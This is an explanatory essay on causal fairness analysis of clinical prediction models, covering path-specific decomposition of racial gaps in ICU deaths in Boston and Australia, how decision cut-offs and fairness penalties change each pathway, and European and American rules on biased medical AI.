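Comparing a model's choices with the surgeons' can show whether the model changed an inequality, but not where the inequality came from. If White patients in intensive care die more often than Black patients, it may be because they are older, have different illnesses or receive different treatment. Causal methods are meant to estimate how much each of these factors contributes to the gap, and then how each affects a model's scores and decisions.

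### The standard fairness model

Much of this work relies on a diagram called the standard fairness model, which *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) presents as a simple, general way to write down causal assumptions. It sorts the variables into four kinds:

- X is the group, with x₁ for the majority and x₀ for the minority.
- Z contains the confounders, such as age and sex. They may differ between groups, but group membership doesn't cause them.
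- W contains the mediators, such as the diagnosis on admission. Group membership may affect them, for example through access to care.
- Y is the outcome, such as death in hospital.

Three routes link a patient's group to the outcome. The direct effect is the difference in outcome between patients from different groups who have the same confounders and mediators. The indirect effect runs through the mediators. The spurious effect, also called the confounded effect, comes from differences in the confounders. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) attributes these three measures to a 2018 paper by Zhang and Bareinboim.

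In symbols, Y(x₁) is the outcome a patient would have had as a member of the majority. Y(x₁, W(x₀)) is the outcome she would have had if she belonged to the majority but kept the mediators of a minority patient. Then:

direct effect = average of Y(x₁, W(x₀)) − Y(x₀) among minority patients

indirect effect = average of Y(x₁) − Y(x₁, W(x₀)) among minority patients

confounded effect = average of Y(x₁) among majority patients − average of Y(x₁) among minority patients

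When these are added together, the middle terms cancel and leave the majority's average outcome minus the minority's. (The papers define the indirect and confounded effects with the opposite sign and subtract them.)

Nobody can observe the same patient as a member of both groups. But if the diagram is right and leaves out nothing important, an analyst can use majority patients with similar records as substitutes. The calculation then needs only four death rates.

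### Deaths in intensive care in Boston and Australia

Plečko and colleagues applied this method to the Boston patients in MIMIC-IV and to 1,035,890 intensive care patients at 181 Australian hospitals between 2018 and 2024. The Australian data came from a registry that covers 98% of the country's intensive care units, and 38,736 of the Australian patients were Indigenous. The confounders were age and sex and, in the Australian data, a measure of how well-off the patient's postcode was. The mediators included the admission diagnosis, whether the admission was planned, and measures of chronic health and severity of illness.

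In the table, "minority" means African-American patients in Boston and Indigenous patients in Australia. The two middle death rates come from adding the published effects to the published death rates.

| Patients | Died, Boston | Died, Australia | Change from the row above | Boston, in points | Australia, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 6.9% | 7.9% | | | |
| Majority, with the minority's mix of confounders and mediators | 7.9% | 8.4% | Direct effect | +1.0 | +0.5 |
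| Majority, with the minority's mix of confounders | 6.6% | 5.7% | Indirect effect | −1.3 | −2.7 |
| Majority | 7.7% | 7.5% | Confounded effect | +1.1 | +1.8 |
| **Majority minus minority** | | | **Total** | **+0.8** | **−0.4** |

The total gaps in the two countries have opposite signs, but the effect along each pathway has the same sign in both. The Australian total is small even though the indirect effect there is nearly seven times as large.

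The confounded effect favours minority patients mainly because they were younger, by an average of 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston. But needing intensive care at 50 instead of 66 is not an advantage. Plečko and colleagues warn that we can't tell from the sign of an effect whether a group suffers discrimination.

The indirect effect disadvantages minority patients. In Australia, 69% of Indigenous patients and 45% of other patients entered intensive care for medical rather than surgical reasons. The figures in Boston were 75% and 60%. Minority patients also had more unplanned admissions and worse chronic health. Their illness on arrival was more severe in Australia after adjustment for age, with no clear difference in Boston.

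These results held up when the researchers removed up to 5% of patients whose characteristics were rare in one of the groups, and when they filled in Indigenous status for the 5.4% of Australian patients who were missing it. But the pathways interact. For example, an urgent admission adds more to the risk of death for older patients than for younger ones. Taking the steps in a different order could therefore change the size of each effect.

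### Why minority patients appear to be protected

The direct effect is surprising because minority patients were less likely to die than other patients with similar records. The researchers attribute this to selection: if poor access to primary care brings in more minority patients with preventable conditions, more of them will be less ill than their records suggest.

Suppose 100 people in each group develop pneumonia, and all would have identical records if they arrived in intensive care. In each group, 40 are gravely ill and have a 30% risk of death, while 60 are less ill and have a 5% risk. Family doctors successfully treat 40 of the less ill patients in the majority group, who then never need intensive care, but none in the minority group.

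| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill patients admitted | 40 | 40 |
| Less ill patients admitted | 20 | 60 |
| Expected deaths | 13 | 15 |
| Death rate in intensive care | 21.7% | 15.0% |

Belonging to the minority seems to lower the risk of death by 6.7 points, although two more of its members die.

Admission rates in Australia fit this account. After adjusting for age, Plečko and colleagues found that Indigenous people were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely to enter after planned surgery. The protective effect was also concentrated among medical admissions. Across 12 combinations of age group and admission type, it tended to be larger where the excess in admissions was larger (correlation 0.45). Indigenous patients who survived were also more likely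 to return to intensive care, especially in the categories where the apparent protection was greatest.

The correlation is weaker evidence than its reported interval of 0.22 to 0.68 suggests. That interval allows for chance differences among patients but not for having only 12 categories. If we treat the categories as a sample, the interval is roughly −0.17 to 0.81. More disease in the Indigenous population would also raise admissions, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't include how common each disease was. They also had no comparable admission rates for Boston, so the explanation there rests largely on the similarity between the two countries.

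Other explanations are possible. The researchers doubt that biology is responsible, because the effect is largely absent among surgical patients and the two minority populations have very different ancestry. Better results from treatment also seem an unlikely cause. *Evaluating equitable care in the ICU* (Struja, Matos and colleagues, 2025) found no differences by race or ethnicity in the outcomes of three life-sustaining treatments. Differences in end-of-life care are harder to rule out. *Racial Disparities in ICU Outcomes* (2021), a systematic review, reports that many studies found less advance care planning and more intensive treatment at the end of life among Black patients. Such treatment could postpone some deaths until after discharge, and the Boston analysis counts only deaths in hospital.

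In Australia, even the sign of the direct effect is in doubt. In *Twelve‐month mortality outcomes for Indigenous and non‐Indigenous people admitted to intensive care*, Secombe, Brown and colleagues (2022) used the same registry and adjusted for age, diagnosis, severity and socioeconomic status. They found that Indigenous patients had 11% higher odds of dying in hospital (interval 1% to 22%). Paul Secombe and David Pilcher worked on both studies.

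The earlier study covered 2017 to 2019, left out repeat admissions and adjusted for differences between hospitals. The hospital adjustment could matter a lot. If hospitals with many Indigenous patients admit people who are less ill, an analysis that pools all hospitals will make Indigenous patients look protected. Comparing patients within the same hospital would avoid this. Nobody seems to have run both analyses on the same patients, which would show how much the adjustment matters.

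Secombe and colleagues also point out that the severity scores were calibrated on broad populations, not specifically on Indigenous patients. The direct effect includes anything that group membership still predicts after the analyst has accounted for the other variables, so a score that overstates severity for Indigenous patients would make them look protected.

*Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) follows patients for longer, splitting the gap in survival by causal pathway at each point up to 180 days after admission. It uses data on 249,958 Australian patients from 2023 and 2024. The direct effect remained protective and levelled off after about 50 days. By then the indirect effect had lowered Indigenous patients' survival by almost 3 percentage points, and it kept growing. The total gap was close to zero because the pathways offset each other.

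This makes it less likely that the Australian result comes only from deaths shortly after discharge. However, the patients overlap with those in the 2025 study, so this isn't an independent replication. It also doesn't resolve the disagreement with Secombe and colleagues, who found 24% higher adjusted odds of death within 12 months for Indigenous patients. For readmission, the direct effect again pointed to a greater burden on Indigenous patients, but the intervals were too wide to establish the size of the effect.

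### How a cut-off changes each pathway

A model trained on these records can pass the same effects on to its scores, and the cut-off can then change them. Plecko and Bareinboim measure the cut-off's part with the margin complement. In symbols, with S for the score, t for the cut-off and 1(S ≥ t) for the yes-or-no decision:

M = 1(S ≥ t) − S

They prove that the best possible score has exactly the same direct, indirect and confounded effects as the outcome. This score gives each patient the average outcome among everyone with the same group, confounders and mediators. The effects match because the death rates in the four-row calculation are all weighted averages of these average outcomes, so replacing each patient's outcome with her score leaves those rates unchanged.

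Since the decision equals S + M for every patient, each pathway splits in two:

effect on the decision = effect on the outcome + effect on the margin complement

The first part is inherited from the records, and the second is what the cut-off adds or removes.

To illustrate this, Plecko and Bareinboim add a PhD to their hiring example. Suppose 50% of the women and 70% of the men have one. A woman without a PhD has a 10% chance of being hired. Being a man adds 10 percentage points, and having a PhD adds 50. The best scores are then 0.1 for women without a PhD, 0.2 for men without one, 0.6 for women with one, and 0.7 for men with one. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company hires everyone with a PhD and nobody else.

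| Pathway | Inherited from the outcome | Added by the cut-off | Gap in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 points | −10 points | 0 |
| Through the PhD | 10 points | +10 points | 20 points |
| **Total** | **20 points** | **0** | **20 points** |

The cut-off removes the direct effect of sex and doubles the effect that runs through the PhD. The total gap stays the same, so an auditor who looked only at the total would miss both changes.

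In the paper's formula, the cut-off widens the gap along both pathways, which would give a total of 40 points with these numbers. That formula is right for a qualification measured on a continuous scale, but in the paper's equations the qualification is a degree that each applicant either has or lacks.

Whether each part is acceptable is a separate decision. Plecko and Bareinboim build on the legal idea of business necessity, which can allow an employer to use relevant information even when this produces a gap between groups. Under their "weak" version, the scores may reproduce a pathway's effect on the outcome, but the cut-off must not change that effect. Under the "strong" version, the cut-off may change it by any amount. If a pathway has no such justification, neither the scores nor the cut-off may produce a gap along it.

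They also consider separate cut-offs for each group, which change only the direct effect. A hospital could use separate cut-offs to offset a gap that runs through diagnosis or age, but the effect along that pathway would remain.

### Acute care in the Boston hospital

In the MIMIC-IV example, the half of patients most likely to die in hospital or stay more than ten days remain in the most acute unit. The confounders are age, sex and chronic health. The mediators are the diagnosis, an overall severity score, blood oxygen relative to the oxygen supplied, and the levels of lactate and a liver enzyme.

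The direct effect is positive for both the outcome and the margin complement. African-American patients therefore have a lower chance of staying in the acute unit than White patients with the same confounders and mediators, and the cut-off widens the difference. The cut-off's contribution is large for only a small minority of patients.

The other two pathways, indirect and confounded, are harder to interpret. According to the text, their effects are negative and make African-American patients more likely to receive acute care. But the paper's formula subtracts these effects, so negative values should favour White patients. In an example about government salaries, the same paper interprets negative indirect effects as favouring men, who are in the position of White patients here. The hospital text would be correct if the figure shows the effects with their signs already reversed. That reading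 would agree with the study of deaths, in which the mediators raised minority patients' risk.

Plecko and Bareinboim don't explain why the direct effect exists. The study of deaths suggests that selection may be the reason, since it found a direct effect in the same direction in the same database, and death is one of the two parts of the outcome here. If so, the model could turn the effect of selection into lower priority for acute care.

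In the pneumonia example, all 160 admitted patients have identical records apart from their group, so the best possible score is 0.217 for the majority and 0.150 for the minority. With a cut-off of 0.18, the hospital keeps all 60 majority patients in the acute unit and moves all 100 minority patients out. Forty of those it moves are gravely ill, with the same 30% risk of death as the gravely ill patients it keeps. The share of patients kept in the acute unit differs between the groups by 100 points, of which 6.7 are inherited and 93.3 are added by the cut-off.

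The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, so a calibration check would not detect the problem. A severely ill minority patient loses her place because other members of her group arrived with conditions that a family doctor could have treated. Poor access to primary care would bring more of the group into intensive care and then lower their priority there.

The effect could also outlast its cause. If a new clinic began treating the milder cases, minority patients who still reached intensive care would have a 21.7% risk of death, but the model would keep scoring them at 0.150 until someone retrained it. This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which tested it. The effect would be smaller for a model with measurements good enough to distinguish gravely ill patients from the rest.

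### Testing the assumptions

The selection account conflicts with an assumption of the method that led to it. The standard fairness model assumes that no hidden cause links group and outcome. But if hidden illness and group membership both affect who reaches intensive care, the two become associated among admitted patients, even if they are unrelated in the population. The direct effect would then partly or wholly reflect differences in hidden illness, so it could not be interpreted as an effect of race on survival in intensive care. The score would still inherit it, because the proof holds for the averages in the records, whatever produced them.

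Plečko names genetic variation and remoteness as two other possible hidden causes in the Australian data. Remoteness seems particularly important because 52.1% of Indigenous patients in the data that Secombe and colleagues used lived in outer regional or remote areas, compared with 14.1% of other patients. For cases like this, Plečko and Bareinboim suggest partial identification, which gives a range of possible effects instead of a single figure. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* uses the same approach for counterfactual measures of fairness.

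Missing information about wealth is also a problem in the Boston data. Plečko and colleagues argue that including it would make the protective effect larger, because minority patients tend to be poorer and poverty raises the risk of death. Their argument is reasonable for poverty, but it doesn't cover every social difference that affects who is admitted.

Analysts must also decide which variables are confounders and which are mediators. Chronic health is a mediator in the study of deaths and a confounder in the acute care example, although both use MIMIC-IV and share two authors. Reclassifying it from mediator to confounder moves the contribution of chronic illness from the indirect effect to the confounded one. The direct effect doesn't change, because it is calculated with both kinds of variable held constant. A reader who attributes only the indirect effect to disadvantage would then reach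 a different conclusion from the same records. Socioeconomic status is also hard to classify, since discrimination may be one reason why a group is poorer.

No real model gives every patient the best possible score, so Plecko and Bareinboim add a third part to each pathway, the difference between the effect on the model's score and the effect on the best possible score. This divides the estimation term, which came from the earlier split of the allocation gap, among the three pathways. In their analysis of COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending, race had no statistically significant direct effect on recorded reoffending, but it did have one on the company's score. The records alone therefore don't seem to explain race's direct effect on the score.

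*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) takes this further by replacing real-world relationships one at a time with a language model's and measuring how each pathway changes. In survey data on marijuana use, Google's Gemma 3 27B changed the direct and confounded effects through both its assumptions about people's characteristics and its predictions of who used the drug. Some of the estimates are very uncertain, such as the model's indirect effect of 1.0 ± 4.9 points.

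The inherited part of each pathway includes any bias in the recorded outcome (label bias). Hospitals record deaths reliably, but whether a stay exceeds ten days depends partly on when staff decide to discharge the patient and whether she has somewhere to go. *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias* (Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl, 2024) proposes causal criteria for deciding when a stand-in label is biased. An analyst could apply these criteria before splitting the gap.

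Measurement errors can also create a separate pathway. Zhang, Jung and Mahajan (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated how much racial differences in oxygen readings affect the use of ventilators. In MIMIC-IV and a second American database, they found little effect on whether patients were put on a ventilator. They found a larger effect on how long patients stayed on one, though it differed between the databases.

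A patient's recorded group can also be wrong. Secombe and colleagues found poor agreement between the intensive care registry and the national death index on which deceased patients were Indigenous. Counting patients as Indigenous if either source recorded them as such added 353 patients and raised the adjusted odds ratio for death within 12 months from 1.24 to 1.55. The method itself produces part of that increase, because the death index can add only people who have died.

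Some scholars argue that race can't have a causal effect because nobody can change it in an experiment. Traag and Waltman reply that we can still ask what would have happened if a White person had been Black. They accept that this question is hard to define, since it is unclear what else about the person should change, and they offer no definitive answer.

The problem is easier for some decisions than for others. A researcher could show doctors the same chart with a different race on it and see whether they choose a different treatment. It is much less clear what it would mean for a Black patient to have been White with the same chronic illnesses, when those illnesses may reflect decades of living as a Black person. The four death rates still describe how deaths differ between patients with similar records, whether or not one accepts that race caused the difference.

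## Matching the remedy to the source of the inequality

Whether a remedy helps depends on what caused the inequality. Suppose three hospitals each have 1,000 patients in group A, 1,000 in group B and 400 monitored beds. In the first hospital, group B is sicker and the records are accurate. In the second, group B is sicker by the same amount, but staff have missed 100 of its cases. In the third, the groups are equally sick, but staff have missed 100 cases in group B.

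Each hospital could divide the beds between the groups in proportion to recorded cases, or it could give each group 200 beds. The equal split would result if developers forced the model to give both groups the same distribution of scores and the hospital then used a single cut-off. Within each group, patients with a recorded need come first.

| Hospital | Patients in need, A and B | Recorded cases, A and B | In need without a bed if beds follow the records, A and B | In need without a bed if each group gets 200, A and B |
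|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 and 300 | 200 and 300 | 40 and 60 | 0 and 100 |
| Second | 200 and 300 | 200 and 200 | 0 and 100 | 0 and 100 |
| Third | 300 and 300 | 300 and 200 | 60 and 140 | 100 and 100 |

In the first hospital, forcing equal shares meets all of group A's need but leaves a third of group B's patients in need without a bed. In the second, a model that matches the records does the same harm. Equal shares help only in the third hospital, where the whole difference in the records is an error. In each hospital, both rules leave the same total number of patients in need without a bed, so managers who tracked only that total would have no reason to prefer either rule.

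### Remedies for each source

The first hospital's gap comes from illness. Prevention, better housing and earlier access to a doctor can make group B healthier, but changes to the model cannot. Until group B's health improves, the hospital should expect an accurate model to give that group more beds. More capacity would help both groups.

The second hospital has to find its missing cases, and lowering the cut-off for group B is a poor substitute. Suppose the hospital moves 40 beds from group A to group B. All 200 recorded cases in group B already have beds, so the extra beds go to some of the 800 patients with no recorded need. Only 100 of those 800 need a bed, and if the scores don't distinguish them from the rest, about five of the 40 beds go to patients in need. That leaves 40 patients in need without a bed in group A and 95 in group B, a total of 135, compared with 100 before the move.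 If staff had identified the missing cases, all 40 beds could have gone to patients in need, leaving 40 without a bed in group A and 60 in group B.

More records of the same kind wouldn't help either. The hospital needs better measurement or a different label. In the care-management data, changing the label nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black.

More data can reduce estimation error, but the effect on accuracy depends on where the data come from. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 patients from each hospital, added 1,000 from another and measured how accuracy changed for each racial group. On average, the best choice of extra hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 percentage points, while the worst lowered it by 4.1.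 Picking the hospital with the most patients from a group, the highest share of them or the most similar ones did not reliably improve accuracy for that group.

The best guide was whether the new data brought the share of a group that the model flagged closer to the share that had the outcome. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because a model that flags 30% of a group when only 20% have the outcome must be wrong about at least 10% of the group.

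Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models, adjusting the scores to fit the outcomes of 200 patients kept out of training. They conclude that choosing data carefully and then recalibrating gives the best results, and that recalibrating also improves the worst results. Their figures support the second claim only for White patients. With recalibration, the worst choice of hospital lowered accuracy by 5.9 points instead of 4.1 for Black patients, and by 13.0 points instead of 3.4 for patients classed as "Other". Two hundred patients probably include too few from the smaller groups to show what adjustment those groups need.

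Small numbers also limit what the study can show about adding data. In a second test on the Boston records, adding emergency patients lowered accuracy for Black patients with urgent admissions by 4.2 points. But there were only 17 such patients, so each one accounts for 5.9 points.

Where the features carry too little information about a group, adding more patients to the data won't help much and the model needs a better feature. A better feature can also reduce cut-off effects. In the earlier pneumonia example, each group had 40 gravely ill patients whom the records couldn't identify, and the cut-off gave all 60 places in the acute unit to the majority. A lottery among all 160 patients would give everyone the same chance, but only about 30 places would go to gravely ill patients, compared with 40 under the cut-off. A test that identified the gravely ill would be better than either rule because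 all 60 places would go to them, with about 30 in each group if the hospital chose among them at random.

A hospital can also rank patients by how much a place would help them instead of by risk. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ferzana, 2026) simulated 500 patients competing for 30 monitored beds and 50 imaging slots. Ranking by expected benefit produced 18–25% more benefit than a risk cut-off, although the risk predictions were equally accurate. Some advantage was almost guaranteed, because the simulation judged both rules by benefit, which only the first was designed to maximize. A real hospital would have to estimate each patient's benefit, which is much harder than estimating risk because nobody sees how the same patient would have done without the bed. The simulation also doesn't compare groups of patients.

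### Fairness penalties

Some developers try to reduce inequality during training. A model normally learns by minimizing its loss, a number that rises as its predictions get worse. A fairness penalty adds a second number, which rises as the groups' predictions move apart:

training objective = prediction loss + λ × difference between groups

If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ makes the model give up more accuracy to bring the groups together.

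Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested six such penalties at ten strengths. They used records of 198,644 patients at Stanford, 8,074,571 in an American insurance database and 26,170 in MIMIC-III. The tests covered 25 combinations of database, outcome (death, long stay or readmission) and patient characteristic (race, sex or age). Some penalties pushed the groups' scores closer together across all patients. Others did so only among patients with the same outcome, which is a way of equalizing error rates.

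The penalties usually narrowed the difference they targeted but made predictions worse within nearly every group. With few exceptions, the penalties that compared patients with the same outcome lowered performance for all groups, and more so as the penalty's strength, λ, increased. Calibration generally got worse too. In one readmission model, a strong penalty cut the measured difference in scores between age groups from 0.041 to 0.0010, but ranking accuracy fell sharply at every age. One penalty meant to equalize scores between women and men who were later readmitted instead raised the measured difference from 0.0056 to 0.0069 at its highest strength.

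The Stanford readmission model was an encouraging exception. Without a penalty, it ranked Black patients less accurately (0.66) than patients of any other racial group. A penalty that pushed all groups' scores together raised this accuracy to 0.69, but the test set contained only about 45 readmissions of Black patients, so the improvement could be chance.

Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their penalties may reduce performance more than methods that set an explicit limit on the difference between groups. Newer results suggest that the loss varies with the data. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2025), fairness methods lowered performance on average across three datasets but had little effect in the one on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder. *FairSelect* (2026) concludes that no single method suits every clinical model.

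*KAISEN* (2026) used simulated patients to compare two adjustments that developers can make after training. Setting a separate cut-off for each group narrowed the gap in error rates in all 48 runs. Recalibration made the scores more accurate as probabilities but could widen that gap. Before choosing an adjustment, developers therefore have to establish whether the gap in error rates or the accuracy of the probabilities matters for the decision.

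Penalties for unequal error rates also depend on the recorded outcome. In the earlier example, the model was equally accurate for both groups when measured against unequal records, so a penalty would have had no difference to correct, although the model missed three times as many patients in need in group B as in group A.

### Changing the allocation rule and leaving the prediction alone

Separate cut-offs don't change the ranking of patients within a group, while a penalty often makes it worse. Rambachan and colleagues give a more general argument for putting equity into the allocation rule. Their planner, who must fill a limited number of places, gives extra weight to outcomes for a disadvantaged group. If the outcome is the benefit of a place, she selects people in order of:

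group weight × expected benefit

Suppose the weight is 1 for group A and 1.25 for group B, and the last place goes to someone with a weighted benefit of 0.50. The cut-off is then an expected benefit of 0.50 in group A and 0.40 in group B. A planner who cared more about equity would lower group B's cut-off further, but she would want the same predictions. Less accurate predictions would only lead her to choose people who benefit less, including within group B. She would therefore let the model use every informative feature, including group, and would not add a fairness penalty.

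This result holds even if the records are biased, as long as they contain some information about need, because the planner can correct the predictions before setting the cut-offs.

The correction is the weak point because it depends on what the planner in the second hospital knows about the missing cases. If she didn't know about them, she would predict the records accurately and correct nothing. If she knew how many there were but not what those patients had in common, she could only raise all of group B's scores. That has the same effect as lowering the cut-off, which left 135 patients in need without beds.

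A hospital that can't correct its predictions may do better with a model that leaves out some information. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained models to predict costs, the model that left out past spending selected more patients who went on to have several chronic diseases. In theory, a hospital should include past spending and correct for unequal access to care, but leaving it out may be easier than working out the right correction.

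The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on which outcome to predict. Rambachan and colleagues offer a second reading of the care-management case, in which cost was the right outcome for hospitals and insurers trying to make money but the wrong one for society. On this reading, the label wasn't a mistake from the developer's point of view, and better technical advice wouldn't have changed it.

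For developers with other aims, Rambachan and colleagues propose that firms disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule to a regulator, and then be free to use any feature that helps prediction. In their model, this eliminates discrimination because the regulator can see whether a firm treats one group more harshly than the predictions justify. But they assume that firms and the regulator care about the same outcome, and that people with the same recorded characteristics have the same average outcome in both groups. The second assumption can be false when access to care is unequal, and the first was arguably false in the care-management case. Disclosure would have shown that the algorithm in that case predicted costs, but someone would still have had to insist on a different label.

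### Scarce beds and personal treatment decisions

Equity between groups matters most when patients compete for a scarce resource. If a hospital has too few monitored beds, a higher score improves any patient's chance of getting one, but each bed given to one patient is unavailable to the others. Even with perfectly accurate scores, the hospital would still have to decide how to weigh their claims.

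The situation is different when a doctor and patient choose a treatment for the patient's own benefit and there is enough for everyone. Suppose a drug that prevents heart attacks does more good than harm for people whose risk is above 10%. A woman with a risk of 12% should take it. If developers equalize the average scores of two groups and her score falls to 8%, she loses the protection and nobody else benefits. A man whose score rises from 8% to 12% takes a drug that will probably do him more harm than good.

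For decisions like these, the aim should be accurate predictions in every group. This strengthens the case for using race or sex as a feature if it improves those predictions. Using race to move someone up or down a waiting list needs a separate justification, because it leaves another patient worse off. Label bias is harmful in both settings, since a patient can't make a good choice when the risk estimate is wrong.

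Some scores serve both purposes. Doctors use estimates of kidney function to set drug doses, but the same estimates also affect who gets priority for a transplant. Adjusting the estimate to make the waiting list fairer could lead to wrong doses, which is another reason to change the allocation rule instead.

### Who answers for an inherited gap

A developer might accept responsibility for the inequality that a model adds but not for the inequality already in the records. Plecko and Bareinboim propose weak and strong versions of business necessity, which offer a way to write such a rule. Both versions excuse a recorded gap along a justified pathway, but only the strong version allows the cut-off to change that gap.

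In the hiring example, the cut-off doubled the gap that runs through the PhD. If the law accepts the PhD as relevant to the job, the company fails the weak test on that pathway and passes the strong one. The law would probably not accept any direct effect of sex, so the company would also fail on the direct pathway, even though the cut-off happened to cancel the direct effect in the scores.

Regulators would have to specify which version applies. If a court ruling on the COMPAS tool permitted the indirect and confounded effects of race but didn't mention the cut-off, auditors could show that the cut-off widened the gaps those effects produce, but not that this broke the court's rule.

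Both versions start from the recorded outcome, so they hold developers responsible for too little when the label is poor. A developer who predicts costs accurately adds nothing to the gap in costs, so a rule that covered only added inequality would give that developer no reason to look for a better label.

It seems more reasonable to assign responsibility to whoever could have reduced the gap. Developers choose the label, features and training data, so they should answer for any inequality that a feasible alternative would have removed, even if it began in the records. Hospitals set the cut-off and the number of places. Neither can do much about housing or access to family doctors, which are mainly government responsibilities, but both can avoid presenting the resulting gap as a model error.

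### European and American rules

The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes the provider, usually the company that develops a system, responsible for inherited bias as well. For high-risk systems, Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Providers must also take steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to limit feedback from biased outputs. It is less clear how Article 15 applies to a fixed model that a hospital occasionally retrains, although the feedback could be just as strong.

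These duties did not yet apply in late 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, shortly before most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a stand-alone use, and medical devices are among the regulated products. A proposal from December 2025 could remove many clinical models from these rules. According to Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*, it would exempt AI medical devices from the high-risk requirements, although the European Commission could add specific requirements later.

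The July amendment also makes audits easier. Analysts can't measure a gap between ethnic groups without knowing patients' ethnicity, which European law treats as specially protected data. The new Article 4a, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data, with safeguards, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that organizations using these systems may do so too, but only to prevent unlawful discrimination or risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

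American law focuses on how health programmes use a tool. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. It prohibits health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the use of these tools, so it applies more directly to hospitals than to software companies. The rule also covers paper flowcharts for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, so a hospital can't avoid it by replacing a model with a checklist.

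The rule took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025). In July 2026, the part of the Code of Federal Regulations that contains it, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), was still based on the May 2024 regulation. It is less certain how vigorously the government enforces the rule. Before the 2025 deadline, the American College of Radiology reported shifts in policy priorities, a major reorganization of the health department and the removal of several online compliance resources.

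Besides the general prohibition, hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of the six listed characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule doesn't require hospitals to use a particular fairness measure or inspect the training data. These duties would probably apply to a tool with separate cut-offs by race. The care-management algorithm did not use race, so unless it used another listed characteristic, such as age, a hospital would have had no specific duty to look for the problem. The general prohibition would still have applied, but the hospital would first have had to notice that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.
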